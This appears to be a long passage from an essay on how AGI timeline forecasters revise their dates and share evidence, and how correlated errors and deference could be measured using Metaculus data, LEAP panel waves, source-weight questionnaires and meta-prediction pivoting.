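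Barron and colleagues report two results that may still apply to AGI. In one study, private information made up 20 per cent of what analysts knew a year before an annual earnings announcement and 56 per cent just before it. If AGI forecasts follow the same pattern, they probably depend mostly on public information, because they look years ahead. In the other, consensus among analysts rose immediately and stayed higher after some companies they covered began publishing quarterly results for each part of their business. A regular public measurement such as METR's time horizons could have had the same effect on AGI forecasters.

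Barron and colleagues' model assumes that any information two analysts share is known to all of them. That assumption fails for Kokotajlo and Lifland, who run the same model of AI progress when most other forecasters don't. Barron and colleagues also left open what happens when analysts revise their forecasts after seeing one another's.

### The history of Metaculus's AGI date

Since August 2020, Metaculus has asked forecasters when the first general AI will arrive. Their forecast changed most in the year to spring 2023, when the predicted date moved about 26 years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Leong (2023) noted the new dates in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* on 24 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.

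The later path comes from Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), saved versions of the Metaculus question page *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), and a copy that Longterm Wiki made in March 2026.

| Time of forecast | Date for the first general AI |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 |
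| Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
| By August 2025 | July 2032 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 |

The crowd forecasts of mid-2057 and October 2031 are almost 26 years apart, so at least one must be wrong by about 13 years or more, whenever general AI arrives. Averaging had already removed much of the individual error from both, so a large part of that mistake was probably shared by the forecasters in that crowd, although we can't yet tell which crowd it was.

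The sharp moves in 2022 seem to have been on Metaculus's easier question, about weakly general AI. In April, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported that the forecast date had fallen by six years to 2036. Leong called the forecast event the first AGI, but a commenter described its four tasks as almost solved already, and The Decoder gives the earlier date for weakly general AI as October 2042, which is consistent with a six-year fall. Other commenters pointed out that the date had been 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 in October 2021. By spring 2023 it was January 2026, which has now passed without the question resolving.

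Between the August 2025 version and October 2026, the crowd became much more doubtful of a long wait, but no more confident of a very short one. The date by which it gave a 75 per cent chance moved five years earlier, from December 2041 to October 2036, while the date for a 25 per cent chance moved four months later, from November 2027 to March 2028. The median, which moved 20 months earlier, does not show this difference.

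Opus 4.5 shows how hard it is to choose the length of a window. Wiblin describes programmers discovering what it could do during December 2025, but Metaculus's date was still November 2033 when he recorded the earlier episode on 29 January. The date moved more than a year earlier by mid-March and almost two more years earlier by October. A window of a few days would have missed nearly all of this movement, while one of several months would have included other releases.

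### When the crowd's date moves but people don't

Metaculus's date can also move even if no forecaster changes their mind. In the month before Leong's 2022 post, the number of forecasters on the question rose from 284 to 354. A commenter asked whether earlier forecasters had moved or newcomers with shorter timelines had joined. Suppose none of the original 284 moved and all 70 newcomers gave dates before the old median. The new median would then be at the 38th percentile of the original group's dates. If those dates followed a normal distribution and a quarter of them were before about 2029, the newcomers alone would explain a drop from 2042 to 2036.

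New forecasters are still joining, though they may matter less now that there are more forecasters overall. A version of Metaculus's page from February 2025 or earlier shows 1,499 forecasters on the general AI question and a forecast date of April 2030. By August, the question had 1,741 forecasters and the date was July 2032.

Metaculus's median gives recent forecasts more weight, which can have a similar effect. If 40 people say 2030 and 60 say 2040, the median is 2040. Suppose the 40 enter 2030 again after an impressive release. If a new forecast counts twice as much as an old one, they now have 80 of the 140 units of weight, and the median moves to 2030 even though nobody's view has changed.

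An event study on the combined date would count shifts caused by newcomers or by the weighting as responses to the release. With each person's own forecasts, the analyst could drop the newcomers and ignore the weights.

### Following the crowd

Forecasters who change their dates may be responding to the crowd instead of the release. Metaculus displays its combined forecast, and its *Less Noise, More Truth* describes a feedback loop in which forecasters share their reasoning and learn from one another. This exchange may make them more accurate, but it makes their revisions harder to interpret.

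In the example where Anna's sensitivity is 2 and Ben's is 1, suppose Ben never looks at the new model and only watches the crowd's date on Metaculus. That date moves by two years for each unit of news, and Ben moves his own half as far, plus his usual private component. His revisions then have the same variance as before, and their correlation with Anna's is still 0.52. So we can't tell from the correlation whether a forecaster studied the release or only watched Metaculus.

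Timing might help show whether a forecaster is reacting to a release or following the crowd, since a follower has to move after the crowd. Another test is whether the forecaster also moves when the crowd's date changes for reasons unrelated to AI news. If many new people join and shift the crowd's date by two years in a month without a release, and the forecaster's date moves in the same direction, that forecaster is probably following the crowd.

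The Metaculus crowd's date also reaches people who don't use the site. According to a comment on Leong's 2023 post, Epoch AI gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23 when it combined judgement-based forecasts in a review of AI timelines. If such a review averages dates in proportion to their weights, a ten-year move on Metaculus would shift its result by 2.3 years without adding any new evidence. Other commenters argued over whether people should defer to Metaculus at all, and one called its AGI forecasts no more informative than flipping a coin.

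Members of a small group can influence one another even more directly. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) asked its members about AGI. Their probabilities were slightly higher than in an earlier round, when they had given a 32 per cent chance of AGI within 20 years. Nearly the same people took part in both rounds, so newcomers are unlikely to explain the increase. But between the rounds, they had spent several weekly meetings discussing the same report section by section. Their revisions may reflect the report, the discussion or both.

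### The same panel nine months apart

LEAP avoids several of these problems because it surveys the same people repeatedly. For LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave in summer 2025, and it reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Respondents forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

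| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This comparison covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the groups. They may have been more sensitive to the new evidence or catching up with evidence that the experts had already used.

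Individual changes varied much more than the averages suggest. Over the nine months, 74 per cent of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 per cent moved up and 11 per cent moved down by more than a level. If the changes followed a normal distribution, those shares would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, more than four times the experts' average change. Most of the movement was therefore not common to all participants.

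Some of that movement is probably noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Asking some panellists again after two quiet weeks would show how much. Nine months is also far too long to isolate the effect of one release. A single pair of waves gives each person only one revision, which is too few to tell which individuals tend to move together.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes 80 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey opened. Panellists who answered after that had access to evidence that earlier respondents lacked. An analyst with the response times could compare the two groups' forecasts as an event study, though people who answer surveys late may differ in other ways.

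The eighth wave also asked when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median answer, assuming it happens before 2100, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. If the institute repeats this question after later releases, it can directly measure how forecasters revise their AGI dates.

### Named forecasters who moved together

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charted the published dates of fifteen forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, at four points from 2023 to April 2026. Most of those who revised their dates between 2023 and early 2025 moved them earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and several others moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

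Updating together looks like strong evidence of shared news, but the chart can exaggerate how much forecasters moved together. People have more reason to publish a new date when their view has changed, so the chart may leave out those who saw the same releases and kept the same date. FutureSearch also stretched its definition of AGI to include some forecasters and rounded the times of their forecasts to the chart's four points.

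FutureSearch's author felt able to predict which way their own forecast would move next, which shouldn't be possible for a forecaster who has taken in all the available evidence. This matters for event studies because if people adjust to a release in small steps over several months, their revisions in a later quiet window still reflect that release. Subtracting the quiet window would then remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

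The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update gives more detail because its members explained their revisions. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, much like Kokotajlo's. New data from METR was a large cause of both revisions. Both forecasters had estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and tested new models, Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo, unlike Lifland, also lowered the time horizon that full coding automation would require, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much.

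Forecasters who use the same forecasting model can also move together without any news. Wiblin reports that the project's original model left out the growing difficulty of finding further improvements to AI. A December 2025 update corrected this, which moved its authors' dates later by one to two years. Programmers were discovering Opus 4.5 that month, so an event study could mistake the correction for a response to the release.

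### Different lessons from the same release

Forecasters can move in opposite directions on the same evidence. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 per cent, as he explains in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the long-run average of about 210 days. But Greenblatt had thought much faster progress than this was quite likely, so the result disappointed him. Someone who had expected the long-run average could have moved their forecast earlier on the same figures.

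In the revision model, this person and Greenblatt have sensitivities with opposite signs. If Anna's sensitivity is 2 and Ben's is -1, their revision correlation is -0.52, even though both respond to the same news. So a negative correlation is not evidence that forecasters use separate sources.

Forecasters may also disagree about what a release measures. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil differ crucially in how informative they think test scores are about progress towards human-level AI. A record score could move Lifland's date by a year without changing Erdil's, although both had read the same announcement. A reader of Greenblatt's post raised a related objection, that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, which would make it a poor guide to how fast AI was improving.

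By April 2026 Greenblatt had moved the other way. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's update, he gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research. Another commenter calculated that the faster trend in time horizons would explain only about six months of an apparent two-year change. Greenblatt replied that he also expected faster progress in general and more help from AI with the research. He had already corrected part of his first comment after thinking about it more carefully, adding that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Some revisions therefore come from rethinking old evidence, and an analyst could easily mistake them for responses to the latest model.

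### Forecasters who rarely update

Overlap is also hard to see when forecasters publish new dates at different times. Suppose Anna and Ben both revise after every release, and their revisions in the same window have a correlation of 0.52. If Ben instead publishes a new date after only a random quarter of releases, each time accounting for everything since his last date, the correlation falls to 0.13, even though their sources haven't changed.

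The remedy is to add up Anna's revisions between one of Ben's forecasts and the next, then compare that total with Ben's revision over the same period. This restores the correlation to 0.52 but leaves a quarter as many observations. If a forecaster publishes one date a year, collecting twelve observations would take more than a decade.

### Old evidence and shared errors

A revision shows only what a forecaster has learned since the last forecast. In July 2026, Wiblin reviewed eight pieces of evidence from that year and judged that five pointed to earlier dates. The continued doubling of METR's time horizon every four months was not one of the five, because Wiblin had already expected it. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates partly because of the same trend. All three used METR's measurements, but comparing their revisions would reveal this overlap only between Kokotajlo and Lifland.

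Revisions also can't show whether shared news made forecasters' errors more alike. Suppose the errors in Anna's and Ben's AGI dates each have a variance of 36 (a typical error of 6 years) and a correlation of 0.8, so their covariance is 28.8. A release then leads both to make the same revision, with a variance of 9 (typically 3 years).

If the news is sound and the forecasters respond to it correctly, the revision subtracts 9 from the covariance of their errors and from each variance, so the error correlation falls to 19.8/27 = 0.73. If the news has nothing to do with when AGI will arrive, the revision adds 9 to each, and the correlation rises to 37.8/45 = 0.84. The forecasters make the same revisions in both cases, so only the outcome could show which one occurred.

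Corrections to old evidence can reveal some shared information that model releases do not. In January 2026, Wiblin argued that much of the recent progress had come from giving models more time to think, which would soon become too expensive to continue. Redwood Research later found that the cost of using AI on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3 per cent of the cost of hiring a person, and Wiblin withdrew much of the argument. Any other forecaster who moved to an earlier AGI date because of that finding had probably been relying on the same claim. An analyst could therefore add corrections and retractions to the list of events to test which forecasters were using a source before it changed.

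## Can forecasters report which sources they relied on?

An analyst can ask forecasters which sources they relied on, rather than wait for a correction to a source to show who was using it. Forecasters know about the private conversations, early drafts and half-remembered posts that they never cited publicly. But they may be wrong about what influenced them, and some may like to think their views are more independent than they are.

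### The 2022 deference survey

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who gave dates for advanced AI had formed their own views. If so, a community might be counting the views of the same ten or so people repeatedly and becoming overconfident as a result. Clarke invited readers to take a short survey that asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on when advanced AI will arrive, and 91 forum users answered in October 2022.

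Respondents most often named their own "inside view" and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Cotra had written a long report, known as Bioanchors, that estimated when someone could afford enough computing power to train an AI that would transform the economy. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below these four. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not these groupings.

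Some of these people's views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, so the organisers also counted the answers by cluster, with Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky and Bioanchors in one and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* supports the first grouping, since six of the nine pieces in Karnofsky's summary table were Open Philanthropy analyses. A respondent who named Karnofsky and one who named Cotra could easily have relied on the same report.

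Putting Kokotajlo in his own cluster is more debatable. He has recalled changing the numbers he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. A flaw in the structure of Cotra's model would have affected both their dates, though a bad input might have affected only one.

The sample was self-selected and probably unrepresentative even of the forums' users. The survey also had no questions about how much weight people gave each name, or how closely someone had to examine an argument before it counted as their own view. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to people in the main clusters, in which case there was more deference than the counts suggest.

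The "inside view" answers are the hardest to interpret. One reader pointed out that people may not want to admit, even to themselves, that they have no view of their own. Another couldn't remember their answer but thought it was probably "inside view", and now doubted that this would have been true. They had mostly had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts had influenced them a great deal, although they would have given both less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. Two people like this would each report an independent view even though the same two forecasts, the best known in their community, had influenced both.

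No one seems to have repeated the survey since. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people due to attend a summit. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. They gave dates but weren't asked for their sources, so we can't tell how many separate lines of evidence lie behind that narrow range.

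A commenter objected that the organisers had invited like-minded people and, before polling them, given them memos by prominent members of the community. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. That argument was about which risks deserve more money and attention, but the same doubt applies to AGI dates. The organisers could partly resolve the doubt by comparing the answers of people who had opened the memos with those of people who hadn't.

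### Forecasts before and after deference

Clarke proposed that people say whom they defer to, and how, whenever they give a date. One suggested wording is for someone who got 2030 by putting their own numbers into Bioanchors after half an hour's thought, but who hasn't studied the report enough to know whether they accept its assumptions. Another is for someone who adopts Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about it most. An analyst would want to distinguish these cases because only the first person adds any judgement to the shared model, even if only a little.

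A commenter on the post recalled hearing from more than a dozen people, in about 2018, that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When the commenter asked why, these people said that smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter questioned a couple of them further and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so copying did these people no harm, but anyone who counted a dozen separate forecasts would have greatly overestimated the evidence.

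Forecasters can also give two dates, one from their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. Suppose Anna's own reasoning gives 2030 and Ben's gives 2040. If each then moves halfway toward the other, both say 2035. Their average is unchanged, but they no longer disagree, and their errors now have a correlation of 1, regardless of what it was before. An analyst looking for overlap in the underlying evidence should therefore use the dates from the forecasters' own reasoning.

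Some forecasters already try to publish the forecast they would make before deferring to others. One of them, commenting on an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave a 50 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. The commenter usually states numbers close to their own view, so that people don't end up deferring to views that are themselves based on deference. Taking other people into account would make the forecast a bit wider and its median later. But the commenter found it hard to separate their own view from other people's, because it came from talking to a wide range of people, so a forecast made "before deference" may still depend a good deal on what others think.

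The AI Futures Project's members also publish two forecasts, their model's and a final one. In August 2026, for example, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent. He was adjusting for factors the model leaves out, which had little to do with deference. Deference can affect the forecast earlier, through the model's settings.

Kokotajlo's settings show how much deference can matter. The project's simplest model assumes that AI multiplies the speed of programmers at the leading companies, and that the amount by which this multiplier exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current multiplier at 2 and the multiplier needed for an Automated Coder at 20, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling every 3.6 months. Lifland and colleagues explain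 that Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. The milestone is 15 months away if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 21 months away if each takes 5. If Kokotajlo would otherwise have used the survey figure, deference on this one setting moved the simple model's date about six months later.

Greenblatt had also given a private estimate of how much AI speeds up research work, and Kokotajlo used that estimate in arriving at the figure of 2. Averaging their forecasts therefore counts some of Greenblatt's judgement twice.

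### From reported weights to an error correlation

If forecasters report how much weight they give each source, we can estimate how strongly their errors are correlated. Assume that each source on its own implies an AGI date, and that a forecast is the weighted average of those dates. A source's error is the difference between its date and the actual one. If the sources' errors are independent of one another, then:

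covariance of two forecasters' errors = sum over all sources of (first forecaster's weight × second forecaster's weight × the source's error variance)

If only one forecaster uses a source, the other gives it a weight of zero, so it adds nothing to their shared error. Suppose Anna gives a weight of 0.6 to METR's time horizons, 0.3 to trends in computing power and 0.1 to private evidence. Ben gives 0.5 to time horizons and 0.5 to his own private evidence. The typical errors are 5 years for time horizons, 4 for computing trends and 6 for each private source. Squaring these gives the error variances.

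| Source | Anna's weight | Ben's weight | Error variance | Contribution to the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 0.6 | 0.5 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Computing trends | 0.3 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Anna's private evidence | 0.1 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Ben's private evidence | 0 | 0.5 | 36 | 0 |

Using one person's weights twice gives the variance of that person's error:

Anna: 0.6² × 25 + 0.3² × 16 + 0.1² × 36 = 10.8

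Ben: 0.5² × 25 + 0.5² × 36 = 15.25

error correlation = 7.5/√(10.8 × 15.25) = 0.58

Anna's typical error is 3.3 years, and averaging her date with Ben's reduces it only to 3.2. The Jaccard index for the pair is 0.25, because they share one of the four sources they used between them. The index doesn't account for how heavily both rely on that source.

The estimated correlation is sensitive to the weights people report. The correlation is 0.31 if Ben's true weight on time horizons is 0.3 and the rest is on private information, but 0.81 if his true weight on time horizons is 0.7. Few people could say with confidence whether a source accounts for 30 or 70 per cent of their forecast.

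The error variances are a bigger problem because no questionnaire can supply them. With the original weights, increasing the typical error for time horizons from 2.5 to 10 years raises the correlation from 0.29 to 0.84.

Sources' errors are probably not independent either, because a single surprise could make the dates from all four wrong. If the errors of every pair of sources had a correlation of 0.5, the figure for Anna and Ben would rise from 0.58 to 0.86. An analyst should try several plausible correlations and publish the range of resulting figures.

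When one forecaster defers to another, the second forecaster's sources must be counted as the first's. Suppose Ben instead gives 0.4 of the weight to Anna's forecast and 0.6 to his private evidence. Listing only "Anna" and his private evidence as Ben's sources would put their overlap at zero. Replacing Anna with her sources gives Ben a weight of 0.24 on time horizons, 0.12 on computing trends and 0.04 on Anna's private evidence, and the correlation is 0.34.

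A weight can even be negative. Another commenter on Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which people who distrust a sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus might expect AGI sooner because he is pessimistic about current methods. If Anna trusts a source and Ben reacts against it, that source lowers the covariance of their errors.

### How to ask about sources

Crowd forecasts seldom come with an account of their sources, a gap that *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* criticises. LEAP is an exception, as its panellists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves. But it would take a lot of guesswork to infer from these explanations how much weight each panellist gave each source, so it would be better to ask them for the weights.

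Ranking is the easiest method for respondents, and the deference survey used it. But a source ranked first can have a weight of 0.4 or 0.95. Converting ranks to weights with the survey's three, two and one points would give Anna's sources weights of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Ben's two sources are tied, but a ranking forces him to put one first. The estimated correlation is 0.65 if he picks time horizons and 0.40 if he picks his private evidence.

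Forecasters can report weights directly by dividing 100 points among their sources. The AI Futures Project did something similar in August, when each author set weights for the three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder. They gave the most weight to the speed-up of programmers, because it is clearer how large a speed-up would correspond to full automation than what time horizon or how much revenue would.

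The question has to make clear that the points measure reliance rather than trust. When Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of advanced AI, each member of its team judged how likely each model was to be essentially accurate and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch AI then rescaled these judgements and averaged them into weights, which it described as a rough guide to relative trustworthiness. Trust differs from reliance because someone may trust METR's measurements more than any other source and still hold a date they settled on years earlier. Epoch AI's team gave Cotra less weight than Samotsvety or Metaculus, whereas Cotra was the most popular outside name in the deference survey. The two groups contained different people, so we can't attribute the contrast to the questions alone.

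The points people assign can also depend on how the list divides up the sources. If METR's time horizons and its assessment of Anthropic are separate items, respondents may give METR more points in total than they would if METR were a single item. An analyst can measure this effect by sending each version to a random half of the panel.

A third option is to ask forecasters what their forecast would be without a given source. Suppose time horizons alone imply 2030, computing trends imply 2034 and Anna's private evidence implies 2038. With her weights, her forecast is 2032. Without time horizons, the weights on the other two sources become 0.75 and 0.25 and her forecast is 2035, so time horizons made her forecast three years earlier.

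This question doesn't reveal how much a forecaster relied on a source when the sources agree. If all three had implied 2032, removing time horizons would leave Anna's date at 2032, and she would truthfully answer that it made no difference. But 60 per cent of any error in that source would pass into her forecast.

It is better to ask Anna what she would forecast if the source had shown something else. If time horizons had implied 2035 instead of 2030, her forecast would have been 2035 instead of 2032. Her forecast moves three years when the source moves five, which recovers her weight of 0.6. In practice, a questionnaire might ask what date she would give if METR's time horizon were doubling every eight months instead of every four. She would also have to say what date each trend implies on its own. This is a lot of work for every source, so a sensible questionnaire might ask for points on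 all of them and ask the harder question only about those with the most points.

Whichever design an analyst chooses, the answers go out of date quickly. Lifland and colleagues, for example, changed their main source twice between April and November 2026. Forecasters should therefore report their source weights on the same day as their AGI dates.

### Do people know what moved them?

Psychologists have long doubted that people can observe the causes of their own judgements. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters asked directly.

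Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a judgement by thinking of what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would. AGI forecasters might therefore credit a METR report, which is a very plausible cause, and leave out a confident friend, whose influence is slightly embarrassing to admit. They would then overstate how much they rely on the same well-known evidence and understate how much they listen to the same people.

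Even a careful person can find it hard to tell being persuaded by an argument from deferring to the person who made it. A commenter on Clarke's post noted that when someone says AI is a certain number of years away for technical reasons, listeners may believe the reasons persuaded them when they were deferring to the speaker. Clarke admitted doing something like this many times.

Unlike the shoppers, some forecasters write their reasoning down. Kokotajlo can change one setting in the AI Futures Project's model and see how far the date moves, without relying on introspection. But the model can't show why he chose that setting. The AI Futures Project conceded that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple model's results before setting his inputs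 for the speed-up of programmers.

A critic suggested that Kokotajlo, in his earlier use of Bioanchors, had started with an intuition and looked for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo thought that playing with the model had changed his intuition, but added that it was hard to attribute exactly. He was unsure how much he had been influenced by a spreadsheet he edited himself, so a panellist's estimate that METR accounts for 60 per cent of their view should have a wide margin of error.

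People also misreport what they have read or watched. In 2009 the political scientist Markus Prior compared Americans' survey answers about watching television network news with audience measurements from the company Nielsen. Respondents exaggerated the audience threefold on average, and as much as eightfold in some demographic groups. But their answers tracked changes in the audience's size relatively well.

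If AGI forecasters exaggerate in the same way, an analyst who asks them whether they have read METR's report will overestimate how many have. Changes between survey waves may still be informative, but comparing experts with the public would be riskier because one group may exaggerate more than the other. An analyst can estimate the exaggeration by adding an invented report to the list and counting how many people claim to have read it, or by asking a factual question that only a reader of the real report could answer.

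### Giving a source to randomly chosen forecasters

An experiment can measure a source's influence without asking forecasters what influenced them. Everyone on a panel first gives an AGI date. The experimenter then randomly assigns half of them to read a new report and the rest to read an unrelated document of similar length, and asks everyone for a date again. Because the assignment was random, if the report's readers move their dates two years earlier on average and the others move theirs half a year earlier, the report's average effect was about a year and a half.

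The experimenter can also ask the readers how far the report moved their forecasts. If they say three years on average, which is more than the measured effect, they are probably exaggerating the influence of other sources too. If their answers match the measured effect, that is some reason to trust the points they assign to evidence that nobody can randomise.

Such an experiment needs a large panel. In LEAP's repeated question about AI's importance by 2040, individual changes over nine months had a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. If the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times were split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' average changes would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.22 levels. That is slightly more than the experts' average change over that period. Asking for the second forecast on the same day should reduce the variation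 a great deal, since less else can change in an hour. If the standard deviation fell to 0.3, the margin would be about ±0.07.

Even then, the result is an average for a group. Each forecaster either reads the report or doesn't, so one experiment can't give Anna's weight or Ben's. It can show whether experts and superforecasters respond equally to the same source, and repeating it with different reports would build a table of weights for each group.

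Another commenter on Clarke's post suggested a variant that measures deference by asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, and then asking again. The other person could be an expert in the field, a professor in a different one or a layperson. The commenter proposed comparing the results with a rule that people with no earlier evidence about the claim should multiply their own odds by the other person's. Under this rule, someone at 60 per cent (odds of 1.5) who sees a forecast of 70 per cent (odds of 2.33) should move to 78 per cent (odds of 3.5). People who move less may distrust the other forecaster or think that they both saw the same evidence.

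The same approach could separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who makes it. The experimenter would give everyone the same technical case for an early date, but tell only half of them that a famous forecaster wrote it. If that half shifts its forecasts further toward the early date, the extra shift is deference, even if all of them say the argument persuaded them.

All of these experiments need evidence that forecasters haven't seen yet. METR could show its next report to a random half of a panel a week before publication, but most AGI forecasters have known about the time-horizon trend since 2025, so this method can't test its effect. An experimenter could instead ask a random half of the panel to suppose that METR had found a serious flaw in its measurements, but their answers would again depend on how well people can predict their own reactions.

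## Do forecasters' guesses about each other reveal what they share?

People who can't say what moved their own forecast may still have a fair idea of what other forecasters know. A *meta-prediction* is a forecaster's estimate of what the others will say on average. Suppose Anna has to guess Ben's forecast for Saturday. She knows he has seen the same satellite image, so she can work out how it affected his forecast, but she doesn't know what water temperature he got from the harbour. Her guess therefore relies mostly on the image, while her own forecast also uses anything that only she has seen. The difference between her forecast and her guess indicates how much of her evidence she thinks is private.

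### From two answers to a slope

Palley (2016) proposed a way to use such guesses in a dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, developed it further. In the simplest version, each forecaster has one signal that everyone sees and one that nobody else sees. For AGI, we can think of each signal as a date that the evidence suggests. If *w* is the weight on the private signal, then:

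forecast = (1 - *w*) × shared signal + *w* × private signal

Anna can't see the other forecasters' private signals. But she expects those signals to be right on average, and her best estimate of the right date is her own forecast. Her best guess about the others is therefore:

meta-prediction = (1 - *w*) × shared signal + *w* × own forecast

The first term is the same for everyone, so if we plot each person's meta-prediction against their forecast, the points lie on a straight line with slope *w*. For example, if Anna's AGI date is ten years earlier than Ben's and her guess about the others is four years earlier than his, *w* is 0.4.

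Suppose a panel has a slope of 0.4, an average forecast of 2034 and an average meta-prediction of 2036. Averaging the second equation over the panel gives 2036 = 0.6 × shared signal + 0.4 × 2034, so the shared signal is about 2037. Putting that into the first equation gives an average private signal of 2029. Each panellist had private evidence for an earlier date but didn't fully allow for the others having some too, so the panellists expected one another's forecasts to be later than they were.

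In a large panel, the best combined forecast under this model is 2029, five years earlier than the average forecast. Averaging cancels the errors in the private signals but not the error in the shared signal, which is in every forecast. In a panel of five, the private errors cancel less completely, so the best combined forecast is about 2031. Palley and Soll call this kind of correction *pivoting*.

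The slope also gives the error correlation. If the shared signal has an error variance of 24 and each private signal has one of 36, forecasters who weight the signals by their precision give the private one a weight of 24/(24 + 36) = 0.4. The shared signal then contributes 0.6² × 24 = 8.64 to the variance of each person's error and to the covariance between any two people's errors. The private signal adds 0.4² × 36 = 5.76 to the variance only. The error correlation is 8.64/14.4 = 0.6, which is 1 - *w*, and the same steps give 1 - *w* whatever the two variances are. This gives the slope a big advantage over the weights people say they give their sources, because calculating the correlation from those weights requires an analyst to guess how wrong each source is.

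The table shows what other slopes would imply for the same panel.

| Slope | Shared signal | Average private signal | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2036.5 | 2024 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 2037.3 | 2029 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 2039 | 2030.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 2044 | 2031.5 | 0.2 |

A single unresolved question is enough to estimate the slope, and the estimate improves as more people answer. Suppose the forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 years, and people's guesses about the others scatter around the line with the same standard deviation. With 60 people, the 95 per cent interval for a slope of 0.4 runs from about 0.15 to 0.65. With 300, about the number of experts on the LEAP panel, it runs from 0.29 to 0.51. This interval is much narrower than one from a dozen resolved questions, but it includes only sampling error and assumes the model is right.

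Not everyone on a real panel has private evidence. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) studies panels in which only a share *p* of the members have any. The slope is then *p* × *w*, so a slope of 0.4 could mean that everyone has private evidence and gives it a weight of 0.4, or that half the panel has it and gives it a weight of 0.8. The corrected date is 2029 in both cases, but the error correlations differ, because in the second case two members without private evidence make exactly the same error.

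### Tests on coins, groceries and school science

Because the slope is hard to estimate precisely, Palley and Soll also proposed a cautious version, the *minimal pivot*, which needs only the two averages. It moves the average forecast away from the average meta-prediction by the size of the gap between them. In the AGI example, the gap is two years, so the minimal pivot gives 2032. Rilling's *neutral pivot* moves the forecast twice as far, to 2030. Rilling proved that, for a large crowd that fits the model, this is the furthest the forecast can move without having a higher expected squared error than the simple average for some values of *p* and *w*.

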